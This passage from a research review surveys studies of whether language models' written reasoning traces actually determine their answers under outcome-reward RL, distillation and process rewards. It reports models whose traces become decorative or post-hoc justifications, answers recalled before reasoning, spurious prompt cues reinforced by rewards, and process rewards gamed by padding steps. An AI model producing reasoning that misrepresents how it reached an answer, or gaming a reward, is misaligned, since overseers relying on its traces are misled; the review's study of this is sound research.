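The other task gives a small grid of digits and a list of operations to apply in order, such as mirroring the grid or replacing every 8 with a 6. Accuracy improved here too, but both CIR and SR fell, and the traces shortened to plans. One trace contains only a statement that the model will work step by step and a list of the operations, with no intermediate grids. The list was already in the question, so the trace adds nothing that could help the model answer.

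Yu and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts for the grid task that bypass the steps. That is plausible, because many of the grid operations only move or replace digits, which a network may be able to do in one pass. Finding where two altitudes cross, by contrast, takes a chain of calculations. But the shortcuts can't have been complete, because the grid task is one of the eight on which expert traces helped.

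Reasoning on geometry problems does not necessarily influence the answer. In an appendix on the other models, the trace for the same triangle problem ends up as an instruction to use the formula for the relevant point, and both scores fall. The appendix attributes this result to the 3B model, but that attribution contradicts the main results and is probably a mistake.

### Other sizes, another family and other mathematics

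Yu and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and with Llama-3.2-3B, and found low scores in all three. The 1.5B model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. The 7B model's SR generally improved, but its CIR was still close to zero on some tasks. Llama produced the clearest case of a decorative trace. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

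Accuracy and influence tended to rise together in the 1.5B model, with a correlation of 0.59, but in the 7B model the correlation was 0.22 and not statistically significant. The choice of tasks may partly explain the difference, because they were chosen based on what the 3B model could do, and the 7B model started with less to learn.

Where traces shrank, length normalisation was probably not the main cause. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, which reinforces each token of a short correct response more strongly. Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division, produced much the same traces as GRPO on five tasks, including the same one-sentence plan for a small sudoku.

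The results were very different on competition mathematics, where the same training on the hardest level of the MATH problems raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But reasoning that influences the answer can still be wrong. In one trace that Yu and colleagues print, the model has to find the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square, but the model describes a triangle with the wrong corners and still gets the right area, 4.5. That may be luck, or the model may have had the answer before it wrote the working.

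In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) compared activations on GSM8K across 13 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, saved at different stages of RLVR. A probe could use activations at the final answer to tell early checkpoints from late ones, with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of probe did little better than chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. Probes that detected planted arithmetic errors worked about equally well throughout training.

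Training apparently changed how this model produces its answer more than how it represents the steps, as expected if the answer part of the gradient caused most of the change. But a changed answer token doesn't mean that the answer depends less on the trace. There was also little change to detect, since accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% and the first checkpoint came 200 steps into training.

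### Ratings of image quality

CIR only removes text from a trace. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, instead replaced traces, on a task where language may add little. Their models take an image, write a description of its quality and give a score. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO and one of two rewards. A model receives the score reward when its score is close enough to the average human rating, and the rank reward when it orders pairs of images as people do. Neither reward depends on the description's content.

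They then gave each model a description that it had written for a different, randomly chosen image, or filler tokens of the same length. The figures are rank correlations between the model's scores and human ratings of the image in front of it, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order and 0 is none:

| Model | Own trace | Another image's trace | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.651 |
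| 7B, score reward | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.893 |
| 7B, rank reward | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.930 |
| 32B, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.593 |
| 32B, score reward | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.806 |

Giving the untrained 7B model another image's trace eliminated almost all of its agreement with people, a drop of 0.548. The drop was 0.084 for the model trained with the score reward and 0.011 for the one trained with the rank reward. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with the other training set, and in tests on images unlike those used in training.

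Before training, the traces strongly influenced the model's scores but were not needed for them. When a description of another image replaced the trace, giving false information about quality, the untrained model's scores agreed with human ratings of the other image (0.598) about as well as they normally agreed with ratings of the right one. Filler, which contains no information about quality, did not harm even the untrained model's scores. The model relied on the image instead, and its scores were slightly better than with its own description.

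After training, the 7B models didn't follow misleading traces very far. The filler result shows that they could also do without their own descriptions, which did fit the image. It therefore matters less whether they had learned to notice when a description doesn't fit, much as a model may repair a planted error. The traces still had some influence. With the score reward, 85% of the scores moved towards the quality of the other image, but by too little to change the ranking.

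At 32 billion parameters, the results were mixed. The swap reduced the trained model's performance less than the untrained model's (0.426 compared with 0.614). But the trained model's scores agreed better with ratings of the other image (0.667 compared with 0.584), so they still depended on the description. Its descriptions had also become more informative, which would increase this agreement even if the model relied on them no more than before.

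Li and colleagues also exchanged traces between trained and untrained models, this time for the same image. This separates what training did to the description from what it did to the scoring:

| Size | Untrained model, its own trace | Untrained model, trained model's trace | Trained model, untrained model's trace | Trained model, its own trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.601 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
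| 32B | 0.576 | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.819 |

At 7B, better descriptions alone produced almost the whole gain, and so did better scoring alone. Training had therefore improved both. At 32B, better descriptions produced 0.216 of the total gain of 0.243, while better scoring alone produced only 0.083.

The theory suggests why the traces improved even though the 7B model ended up not needing them. Better descriptions may have earned more reward early in training, while the scores still depended on them, and lost that advantage later. Alternatively, the network may have become better at judging quality, which improved both the description and the score. Tests on intermediate checkpoints could help decide between the two explanations.

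In a third test, the researchers shifted the activations at the end of the trace along the direction in which a probe read image quality, and the rank correlation changed by at most 0.005. This result is less informative than it looks, because the correlation changed just as little in the untrained model, whose scores the swap had shown to follow the trace. The test must therefore have missed the route by which information in the trace reaches the score. A rank correlation would also stay the same if every score had moved by the same amount.

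Finally, Li and colleagues tested whether the reward would reinforce cues unrelated to quality. They added a neutral sentence to each prompt. For most of the training images, the sentence appeared eight times if people had rated the image highly and once if they hadn't. The trained model reached a correlation of 0.891 when the test followed the same rule and 0.594 when the rule was reversed. A model trained with randomly assigned lengths scored about 0.82 in both cases. An outcome reward can evidently strengthen any connection between prompt and answer that increases the reward, though this test doesn't show whether the cue affected the answer through the reasoning trace or bypassed it.

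### Questions the model has seen before

If a model has seen a question and its answer before reinforcement learning begins, it can earn the reward by recalling the answer, and its reasoning may become a justification added afterwards. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) deliberately created this situation in *To Reason or to Fabricate*. They fine-tuned a model on about 5,000 mathematics problems that it usually failed, mostly with the bare answers, and then ran reinforcement learning on the same problems.

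To see whether the trace or the answer came first, they compared two ways of accounting for a correct response. The cost of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so surprising texts cost more:

gap = [cost(answer) + cost(trace, given the answer)] − [cost(trace) + cost(answer, given the trace)]

The same quantity also equals how much the trace makes the answer easier to predict, minus how much the answer makes the trace easier to predict. According to a principle from causal inference research, a description that runs from cause to effect should be shorter than one that runs from effect to cause. A large positive value therefore suggests that the answer came from the trace, and a negative value suggests the reverse.

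| Average gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Problems seen before | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.84 | 13.72 |
| After fine-tuning, mostly on bare answers | 6.08 | 6.92 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 4.28 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the gap by 5.15 on the problems the model had seen and by 2.64 on MATH-500, the fresh set. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model still solves about half of the familiar problems properly and works backwards from a remembered answer on the other half. An average gap close to zero can't show that, because it could equally come from gaps near zero on every problem.

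The measure has a more basic problem. If the model's predictions for the two orders were consistent with each other, the rules of probability would make both sums equal, and the gap would always be zero. A positive gap therefore partly reflects how badly the model predicts text with the answer first, an order that is rare in its training data. Fine-tuning on bare answers makes that order more familiar, which may explain why most of the fall came at that stage and why the gap also halved on MATH-500, whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data.

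MATH-500 problems may have been in the models' training data. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each problem in that set, it completed 21.2% of them word for word. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%, and neither model completed any problem from a newer set. Wu and colleagues also found that random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's accuracy on MATH-500, whereas only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Contamination is less of a concern for the 40 ReasoningGym tasks, because a program generates the questions.

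Lin and colleagues also didn't alter any traces to see whether the answers changed. They found that the right answer became visible in the network's early layers after reinforcement learning, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Their set-up is also artificial, since ordinary training data often includes a worked solution along with a problem's answer.

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the memory path more directly by making models answer without a reasoning trace. For each question, they wrote a reworded version with the same structure but different numbers. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, trained with GRPO, correctly answered 37.3% of the MATH problems from its own training data and 20.4% of the reworded versions. For the Qwen2.5-Math model, the figures were 49.3% and 31.3%. Accuracy on the original and reworded versions did not clearly differ for questions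 published after both models were released. The advantage on the original MATH problems disappeared when the models could reason first.

Models can thus answer familiar questions without relying on the trace, though this is hard to see when the trace is complete. It is still unknown how often a model does this when it has a trace to work from, and how much of the behavior comes from reinforcement learning. For the models they trained themselves, Lan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, but they tested only the final result, so their tests don't separate the effects of the two stages.

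### From small runs to large ones

Two different tests, on puzzles and on image ratings, showed that an outcome reward can raise accuracy while the trace loses influence. On competition mathematics, such a reward raised CIR, and Fu and colleagues also report a stronger link between trace and answer after running GRPO on mathematics and logic. For small models trained on one task, the effect of an outcome reward therefore depends on the task, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the network can learn the task without writing a trace. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself because Yu and colleagues sorted their tasks by scores taken after training. A stricter test would train the direct-answer models first and use their accuracy to predict which traces will keep their influence.

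Frontier developers train much larger models on many tasks at once, let them write far more than 1,024 tokens, and often start from a model that has already learned to reason in writing. Larger models should need a reasoning trace on fewer tasks, but developers also choose harder problems, where a trace should still be necessary. The starting point may also matter, since in RFEval reinforcement learning lowered a model's score far more when applied after supervised fine-tuning than when applied directly to the base model.

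Only the image-quality comparison here includes a model with more than 8 billion parameters. In that comparison, the 32B model followed its traces more than the 7B model did, contrary to the expectation that larger models rely on their traces less. But the 32B model also ended up less accurate, so its training may not have progressed as far.

The effect of mixing tasks is harder to guess. A model that learns to work through hard problems in writing might do the same on easy ones and base its answers on that reasoning too. Or it might learn to tell the two apart and use its reasoning traces only where they improve its answers. Training one model on both kinds of task and measuring CIR on each throughout training would take a manageable amount of compute, even at 3 billion parameters.

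## Comparisons of distillation with reinforcement learning

The first direct comparisons of distillation with reinforcement learning had opposite results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reasoning traces influence answers more in distilled models, while Fu and colleagues found that they do so more in models trained with reinforcement learning. Both groups tested QwQ-32B and the same three distilled R1 models, so the choice of models explains little of the disagreement, which comes mostly from differences in what they measured.

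### Opposite verdicts on the same models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked models for an answer before and after they reasoned, and counted how often it changed. Their multiple-choice questions covered common sense, puzzles told as stories, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, ordinary instruction-tuned models in 25%, and models trained with reinforcement learning in 24%.

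Fu and colleagues used arithmetic, mathematics and logic, and checked whether a random trace or a wrong suggestion in the question lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount. That gives four possible patterns:

| Pattern | Random trace lowers accuracy | Wrong suggestion lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (the ideal) | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
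| Isolation | No | No |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each showed the ideal pattern on five of six datasets. The three distilled models each showed it on three, the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

### Needing a trace, following it and ignoring a hint

In the ideal pattern, the trace affects the answer and the wrong suggestion does not. Reinforcement learning shows no advantage on the effect of the trace alone, since a random trace lowered accuracy in 17 of the 18 tests of distilled models and in 11 of the 12 tests of QwQ-32B and R1. The gap between 83% and 50% therefore comes entirely from how the models handled wrong suggestions.

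Even that gap depends on a cut-off. Fu and colleagues express each effect as a share of the largest loss that was possible:

relative effect = loss of accuracy / largest possible loss

The 32-billion-parameter distilled model missed the ideal on three datasets because suggestions had relative effects of 2.3%, 2.6% and 6.1%. The average effect across all six datasets was 2.5%, compared with 5.3% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model. The distilled model was therefore harder to mislead, although both models reached the ideal on the same number of datasets.

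The two groups also tested different parts of the trace. A reasoning model first writes a long thinking section and then a short worked solution. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the effect of the thinking section. Fu and colleagues randomised the thinking and the solution separately and counted the trace as influential if either affected the answer. For R1, random thinking never had a relative effect above 1.9%, while a random solution had effects of 8% to 72%. The small effect of random thinking doesn't show that R1's thinking is unimportant, because the original solution stayed in place and the thinking could affect the answer mainly through the solution.

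A model can also follow a trace that it doesn't need, as the untrained image-rating models did. If QwQ-32B can already answer a common-sense question without a trace, its own trace won't change the answer, but a nonsensical one still might. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' test detects whether a model needs its trace, whereas random replacement detects whether the model follows the trace it is given.

The choice of tasks also matters, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly picked datasets on which earlier work had found little benefit from written reasoning. The analytical section of the law-school test, which consists of logic puzzles, is a large exception to the low average for reinforcement learning. On this section, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 32% to 89% and QwQ-32B's from 40% to 93%, so the models must have changed at least 57% and 53% of their answers, respectively. On common-sense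 questions, reasoning moved their accuracy by no more than 3 points. Reasoning therefore influenced these models' answers more on tasks where they needed it, as the theory predicts for outcome rewards.

The distilled models' 65% has a less flattering explanation, which is that a model trained always to think first probably often fails to produce an answer on demand. Without a trace, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model got 19% of the common-sense questions right, about the same as guessing among five options. With a trace it got 86%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 87% without a trace and 86% with one. Distillation is unlikely to have erased that much common sense, especially as the same distilled model scored 86% without a trace on the law-school reading test.

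The probabilities fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly spread), the distilled models' uncertainty before reasoning averaged 0.59 on the common-sense questions, compared with 0.14 for instruction-tuned models and 0.13 for those trained with reinforcement learning. Distilled models started out more uncertain than instruction-tuned models on every group of tasks, and more uncertain than models trained with reinforcement learning on all except StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

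Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that distilled models learned general procedures from R1's traces and, because they weren't trained on human preferences, faced less pressure to write reasoning that people like. That may also be true. In either case the dependence is real, because these models often can't answer correctly without writing first. But a model that only needs to write something before answering depends on its trace in a weaker sense than one that takes its result from the steps. Replacing the distilled models' traces with filler, or with traces from other questions, on the common-sense set would show which kind of dependence they have.

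### Reinforcement learning on one model

Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it before and after.

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Before | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets with the ideal pattern | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Average relative effect of a random trace | 61.2% | 58.7% |
| Average relative effect of a wrong suggestion | 7.5% | 5.5% |
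| Average accuracy | 59% | 62% |

They describe this as the largest causal improvement of any method they tested. Yet the trace already had a significant effect on all six datasets before training, so the number of qualifying datasets could rise only if the model became better at resisting suggestions. The trace's average influence fell slightly. One of the three added datasets, LogiQA, qualified because the effect of a suggestion fell from 3.1% to 1.9%.

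The averages combine large increases and decreases. On MATH-500, the test closest to the training data, the effect of a random trace fell from 90.2% to 72.9%, and the effect of a suggestion fell from 13.1% to zero. On addition, the effect of a random trace rose from 69.3% to 93.8%, but the harm from suggestions also rose, from 7.2% to 20.4%.

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from the base model, which has had no instruction tuning. Averaged over the six datasets, the effect of a random trace rose from 41% to 65%, and the effect of a suggestion fell from 56% to 15%. Much of the rise came from addition, where the effect of a random trace went from 5% to 98%, but the average over the other five datasets still rose by about 10 points. Some of the improvement may have come simply from learning to answer questions in a standard form, which a base model has not yet learned to do.

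Han and colleagues also found in RFEval that the starting point mattered. MiMo-7B scored about the same after fine-tuning alone as after reinforcement learning alone, and its scores fell only when one followed the other.

Fu and colleagues compared distillation and GRPO on the same base model and the same set of mathematics problems. They tested both models on MATH-500 and on a version with irrelevant facts added, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a problem that uses neither number. The distilled model scored higher on the original problems and lower on the altered ones. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model harder to distract, which is consistent with its effect on wrong suggestions. But they didn't alter the models' reasoning traces, so the comparison can't show which model's answers depend more on its written reasoning.

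### Traces written with the answer in view

*ReJump* (2025), which maps reasoning as a tree of attempts and jumps between them, finds that distilled models mostly reason more like their teacher than like the base model they started from. Distillation's effect on how much a trace influences the answer should therefore depend on how the teacher wrote its traces.

Developers usually sample traces from a model and keep those that reach the right answer. If the model keeps failing, they often show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of this practice. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. The researchers kept only traces with correct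 final answers, trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, and tested both copies on new problems without showing them the answers.

The model trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as before training. The model trained on traces written to reach a known answer scored 78.9%, a loss of 16.2 points. It lost 27.2 points on AIME problems and 9.5 points on a set of programming tasks, but showed no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Lee and colleagues infer that the damage is confined to tasks where the model has to derive its answer.

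The right answer appeared in the first fifth of the thinking section in 47.4% of the damaging traces, compared with 26.6% of the traces written by a model that couldn't see the answer. The second figure is surprisingly high, but some of it is probably coincidence, since a short answer such as 2 can turn up in a calculation for other reasons.

Accuracy on MATH-500 depended heavily on where the answer first appeared in the training traces. Training on the 438 early-answer traces gave 64.2%, and training on the 497 others gave 86.2%. For the same two groups of problems, traces written without the answer gave 94.0% and 94.8%, so differences between the problems do not explain the gap. Deleting the line that first stated the answer from each early-answer trace raised accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%, although that line made up only about 1.4% of a typical trace.

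The theory of imitation suggests why one line could do so much harm. When a trace states the answer near the start, the student has to predict it from the question alone, through the direct path. On a hard problem it can't, so it learns to guess. It can then copy that answer when predicting the final one, so the text in between doesn't help. Such examples therefore do little to train the student to use the rest of its reasoning.

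The student's own traces showed the habit, though less strongly. On MATH-500, an answer appeared early in 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on traces written without the answer. It also wrote longer responses and gave no answer within the limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. A model that only guessed and then justified its guess would have little trouble finishing, so that behavior can't fully explain the results. Editing the student's traces after the early answer would show how much the later text still affects the final answer.

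Changing the instruction recovered most of the loss. When Lee and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B the answer but told it to derive the result before stating it, the student reached 90.7%, and two neutral instructions reduced the loss to about one point. Seeing the answer was therefore much less harmful than being asked to argue towards it. Showing the answer only for problems the model had failed still lowered the student's score by 4.0 points.

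The effect also varied between models, from 1.2 points for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 29.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Across eight models, the loss was larger the more a model moved its answers forward when it could see them (correlation 0.96). A developer can check for this shift before training a student model.

### Training on second thoughts

Long traces often continue after the first answer, as the model checks its work or tries another method. If students learn to correct themselves from such passages, students trained on traces with more of them should change their first answers more often. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First Try Matters*.

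One study tested eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Four of the models had been through reinforcement learning and four were distilled. The study used a language model to find every point in a trace where a possible answer appeared, and counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The pattern was the same in the distilled models and those trained with reinforcement learning.

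To build six training sets, Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them after the first answer for one set, the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer problems. Averaged over a Llama and a Qwen model, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on traces cut at the sixth answer than on those cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain. The other 0.3 points came from additional reflection, which added 5,636 tokens per response.

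Text that has little influence in the student's own traces can therefore still be useful training material. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections help because they show the student several ways to solve the same problem. Adding reflections to the training data improved the part of the trace before the first answer, but it also produced a lot of text after that answer that rarely changed anything.

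Training students on more traces in which a reflection corrects a mistake did not make them more accurate or better at correcting their own mistakes. The researchers built five training sets, with the share of such traces ranging from none to all. Llama's accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% and Qwen's between 43.1% and 44.8%, with no trend. After a wrong answer, a student's next answer was right about 4% to 6% of the time, whichever set it was trained on.

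Reinforcement learning didn't make reflection much more productive either. Kang and colleagues compared two models trained with reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned versions they started from. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Some reflection does matter, though, since stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer cut its token use by 30% but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.

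### Sound form, wrong content

If students learn mainly to imitate the form of reasoning, errors in the content of their training traces might do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged 4,618 correct traces in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For the run with wrong final answers, they used an equal number of traces that had gone wrong naturally. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks:

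| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Wrong content in the training traces did little harm to the student models until every digit was random, but shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training. Models trained on shuffled steps learned the style of reflection without its function. They still wrote long traces, but more than 92% of their responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

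These scores show what a student can learn from, but not what its answers depend on. The student was already good at mathematics, so it may have learned to work at length from the damaged traces while keeping its own arithmetic. Its answers could then depend heavily on correct steps it never saw in training. Alternatively, it may have learned to rely less on its written numbers, as the tiny transformers did when their training traces contained too many wrong steps. Both possibilities would give similar accuracy, but planting errors in the student's traces would distinguish them.

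Later work confirms that wrong traces can be useful. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports fine-tuning separately on 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces. The incorrect traces produced most of the gain that the correct ones did, in science and coding as well as mathematics. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Traces from a language model, even with wrong final answers, can be better training material than correct solutions written by people, because they are closer to what the student model would write itself. Many of their steps may also be right despite the wrong final answer.

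A stronger test is to train a model on traces that have no connection to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether a trace was a valid search of the maze. For one version, they shuffled the traces between mazes, so that each example had the correct path for its maze but a trace from a different one.

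| Training examples | Mazes solved | Valid traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – |
| Trace of the same maze, then path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Trace of another maze, then path | 83.3% | 0% |

The shuffled traces contained nothing about the right path, so training gave the network no incentive to take its answer from them, but it still raised accuracy by 73 points. The extra tokens may have allowed the network more computation, or the traces may have taught it how grids work in general. The answer in this task is also a long list of moves, so the network can do part of the computation while writing it. A large gain in accuracy from training with traces therefore does not prove that their content influences the answer.

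Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces and recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. The result resembles the mixed stage in the arithmetic networks, whose answers were almost random when the question and trace conflicted. A network can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but when only some are, it can't distinguish which of its own traces to rely on.

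*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) extends the idea to school mathematics. Models trained on swapped traces still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training data. Even for models trained on correct traces, 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems followed invalid traces. The paper cautions that an invalid trace doesn't show whether the model used it to compute the answer. A trace with one bad line may still supply the numbers for the answer.

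### What reinforcement learning inherits

Most developers use reinforcement learning after some form of imitation, so the examples a model sees first may determine what the reward can strengthen. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight of the puzzle tasks where outcome rewards alone had left CIR, their measure of a trace's influence, close to zero. The eight included a small sudoku, a Go problem and the grid task whose traces had shrunk to plans.

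OpenAI's o3-mini wrote solutions to these puzzles as if teaching a student. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 0, 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The fine-tuning text included the reasoning but not the final answer, so the model couldn't learn answers directly from the examples.

| Expert traces | Average CIR after reinforcement learning |
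|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 |
| 64 or 512 | about 0.4 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them. On the grid task, the model now wrote out the intermediate grids. Under the same reward, CIR also kept rising during reinforcement learning when the model had been trained on expert traces, but fell when it had not.

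Part of the increase in CIR may have the same cause as the distilled models' high rate of changed answers. CIR depends on forced early answers, and a model that has learned to work through every problem may become worse at answering early. The higher accuracy suggests that the new reasoning also helped. To measure how much, one could train the same model to answer directly and compare its accuracy on these eight tasks with that of the model trained on 512 traces.

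The maze experiments show that an outcome reward may do little to repair traces that carry no information. After 140 steps of GRPO, the model trained on shuffled traces solved 99.5% of the mazes, and none of its traces was valid. A model trained on matching traces from more open, cave-like mazes went from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the original mazes, traces were usually valid already and remained so. Validity is a property of the trace alone, so these figures don't measure how much the traces influenced the answers, but they show that rewarding the final path did not consistently push the models towards valid traces.

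*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a more hopeful result in its title. Its experiments cover 361 fine-tuned models and separately vary the share of training data with errors in the trace and the share with errors in the answer, from 10% to 100%. The result may differ from the maze result because of what the models knew beforehand. The maze transformers trained on shuffled traces had never seen a valid search of the maze they were given. A pretrained language model has usually seen a lot of sound reasoning before it is fine-tuned on bad examples, so some of the traces it samples may still be good enough for the reward to reinforce.

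## Comparisons of process rewards with outcome rewards

Unlike outcome rewards, process rewards apply to the reasoning steps themselves, and in most studies they made the steps more accurate or better supported by evidence. The answer may still not depend on those steps, and few comparisons of the two kinds of reward have tested whether it does.

### How steps get their scores

The most direct way to label the steps of a solution is to ask people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) had annotators mark the first major mistake in a model's solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and later steps as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels for 1,560 solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) expanded the method to 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions in the PRM800K dataset.

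People can't label every response a model writes during reinforcement learning, so developers use the labels to train a second model, called a process reward model, to judge the steps. Other sources of scores cost less. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares a model's calculations with those in a reference solution. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains with a reward model that grades the whole trace against a rubric for each problem. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

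A developer can use sampled continuations to score a step without anyone judging it. The developer stops the trace after the step, lets the model finish it several times, and calculates the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This score estimates what the theory calls V, the chance of a right answer given the trace so far.

Scoring steps by sampled continuations can give a wrong step a high score if the model doesn't rely on it. These scores differ most from human labels when the model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning. When Jia and Mu planted errors in Gemma-2-9B's solutions to GSM8K problems, the model followed only about 4% of them. Sampled continuations would give those errors an average score of about 0.96, whereas a human annotator would mark them all as wrong.

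A developer could also reward each step by how much it raises this score. That would favour steps that improve the chance of success. An outcome reward already does this on average, but with more noise.

### From step scores to a training reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic process reward as a sum of step scores:

process reward = score of step 1 + score of step 2 + … + score of last step

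It also warns that models can exploit a badly specified process reward more easily than an outcome reward. If the reward is the sum of positive step scores, a model can increase it by writing more steps. Rewarding the share of correct steps instead only partly solves the problem. A trace with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 0.75, and adding four trivial but correct steps raises the score to 0.875.

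Many methods combine the two kinds of reward. Palandye and colleagues use a weighted average:

reward = λ × share of correct steps + (1 − λ) × reward for the answer

In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), the step rewards grow as the model gets better at a question. In a correct solution, each correct step earns +r and each incorrect step earns −r, where r is a constant multiplied by the share of sampled solutions that are correct. With a constant of 0.4 and six correct solutions out of eight, r is 0.3. If every solution is wrong, r is zero and only the outcome reward remains. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instead uses process scores to filter out responses whose reasoning quality doesn't match their outcome.

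### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For reinforcement learning, they repeatedly sampled solutions and fine-tuned the model on a selection of them. For each of ten models, annotators then looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions that reached the right answer.

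Some of the models used a scorer to select solutions. An outcome-trained scorer learns to predict after each step whether the final answer will be right, while a step-trained scorer learns from the human labels.

| Training | How the final answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
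| Reward for final answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers gave nearly the same accuracy as imitating human solutions, but far more faulty reasoning. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If an error counts only when both annotators saw it, the rate of faulty reasoning is 7.9% with final-answer rewards and 4.8% with imitation. If one annotator is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

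In this well-known result, "process-based" training means imitating human-written steps, not being rewarded for correct steps. The last two rows come closer to comparing rewards, and their results hardly differ. The outcome-trained scorer's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcomes it was trained on, so it already provided something like step-by-step feedback. This fits Fan and colleagues' argument that training on outcomes alone can teach a model about steps. Uesato and colleagues caution that the agreement with step labels may be specific to GSM8K.

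The model's starting point also mattered. When the model was first trained to imitate human solutions and then rewarded for its final answers, its rate of faulty reasoning was 12.1% with majority voting, about the same as after imitation alone.

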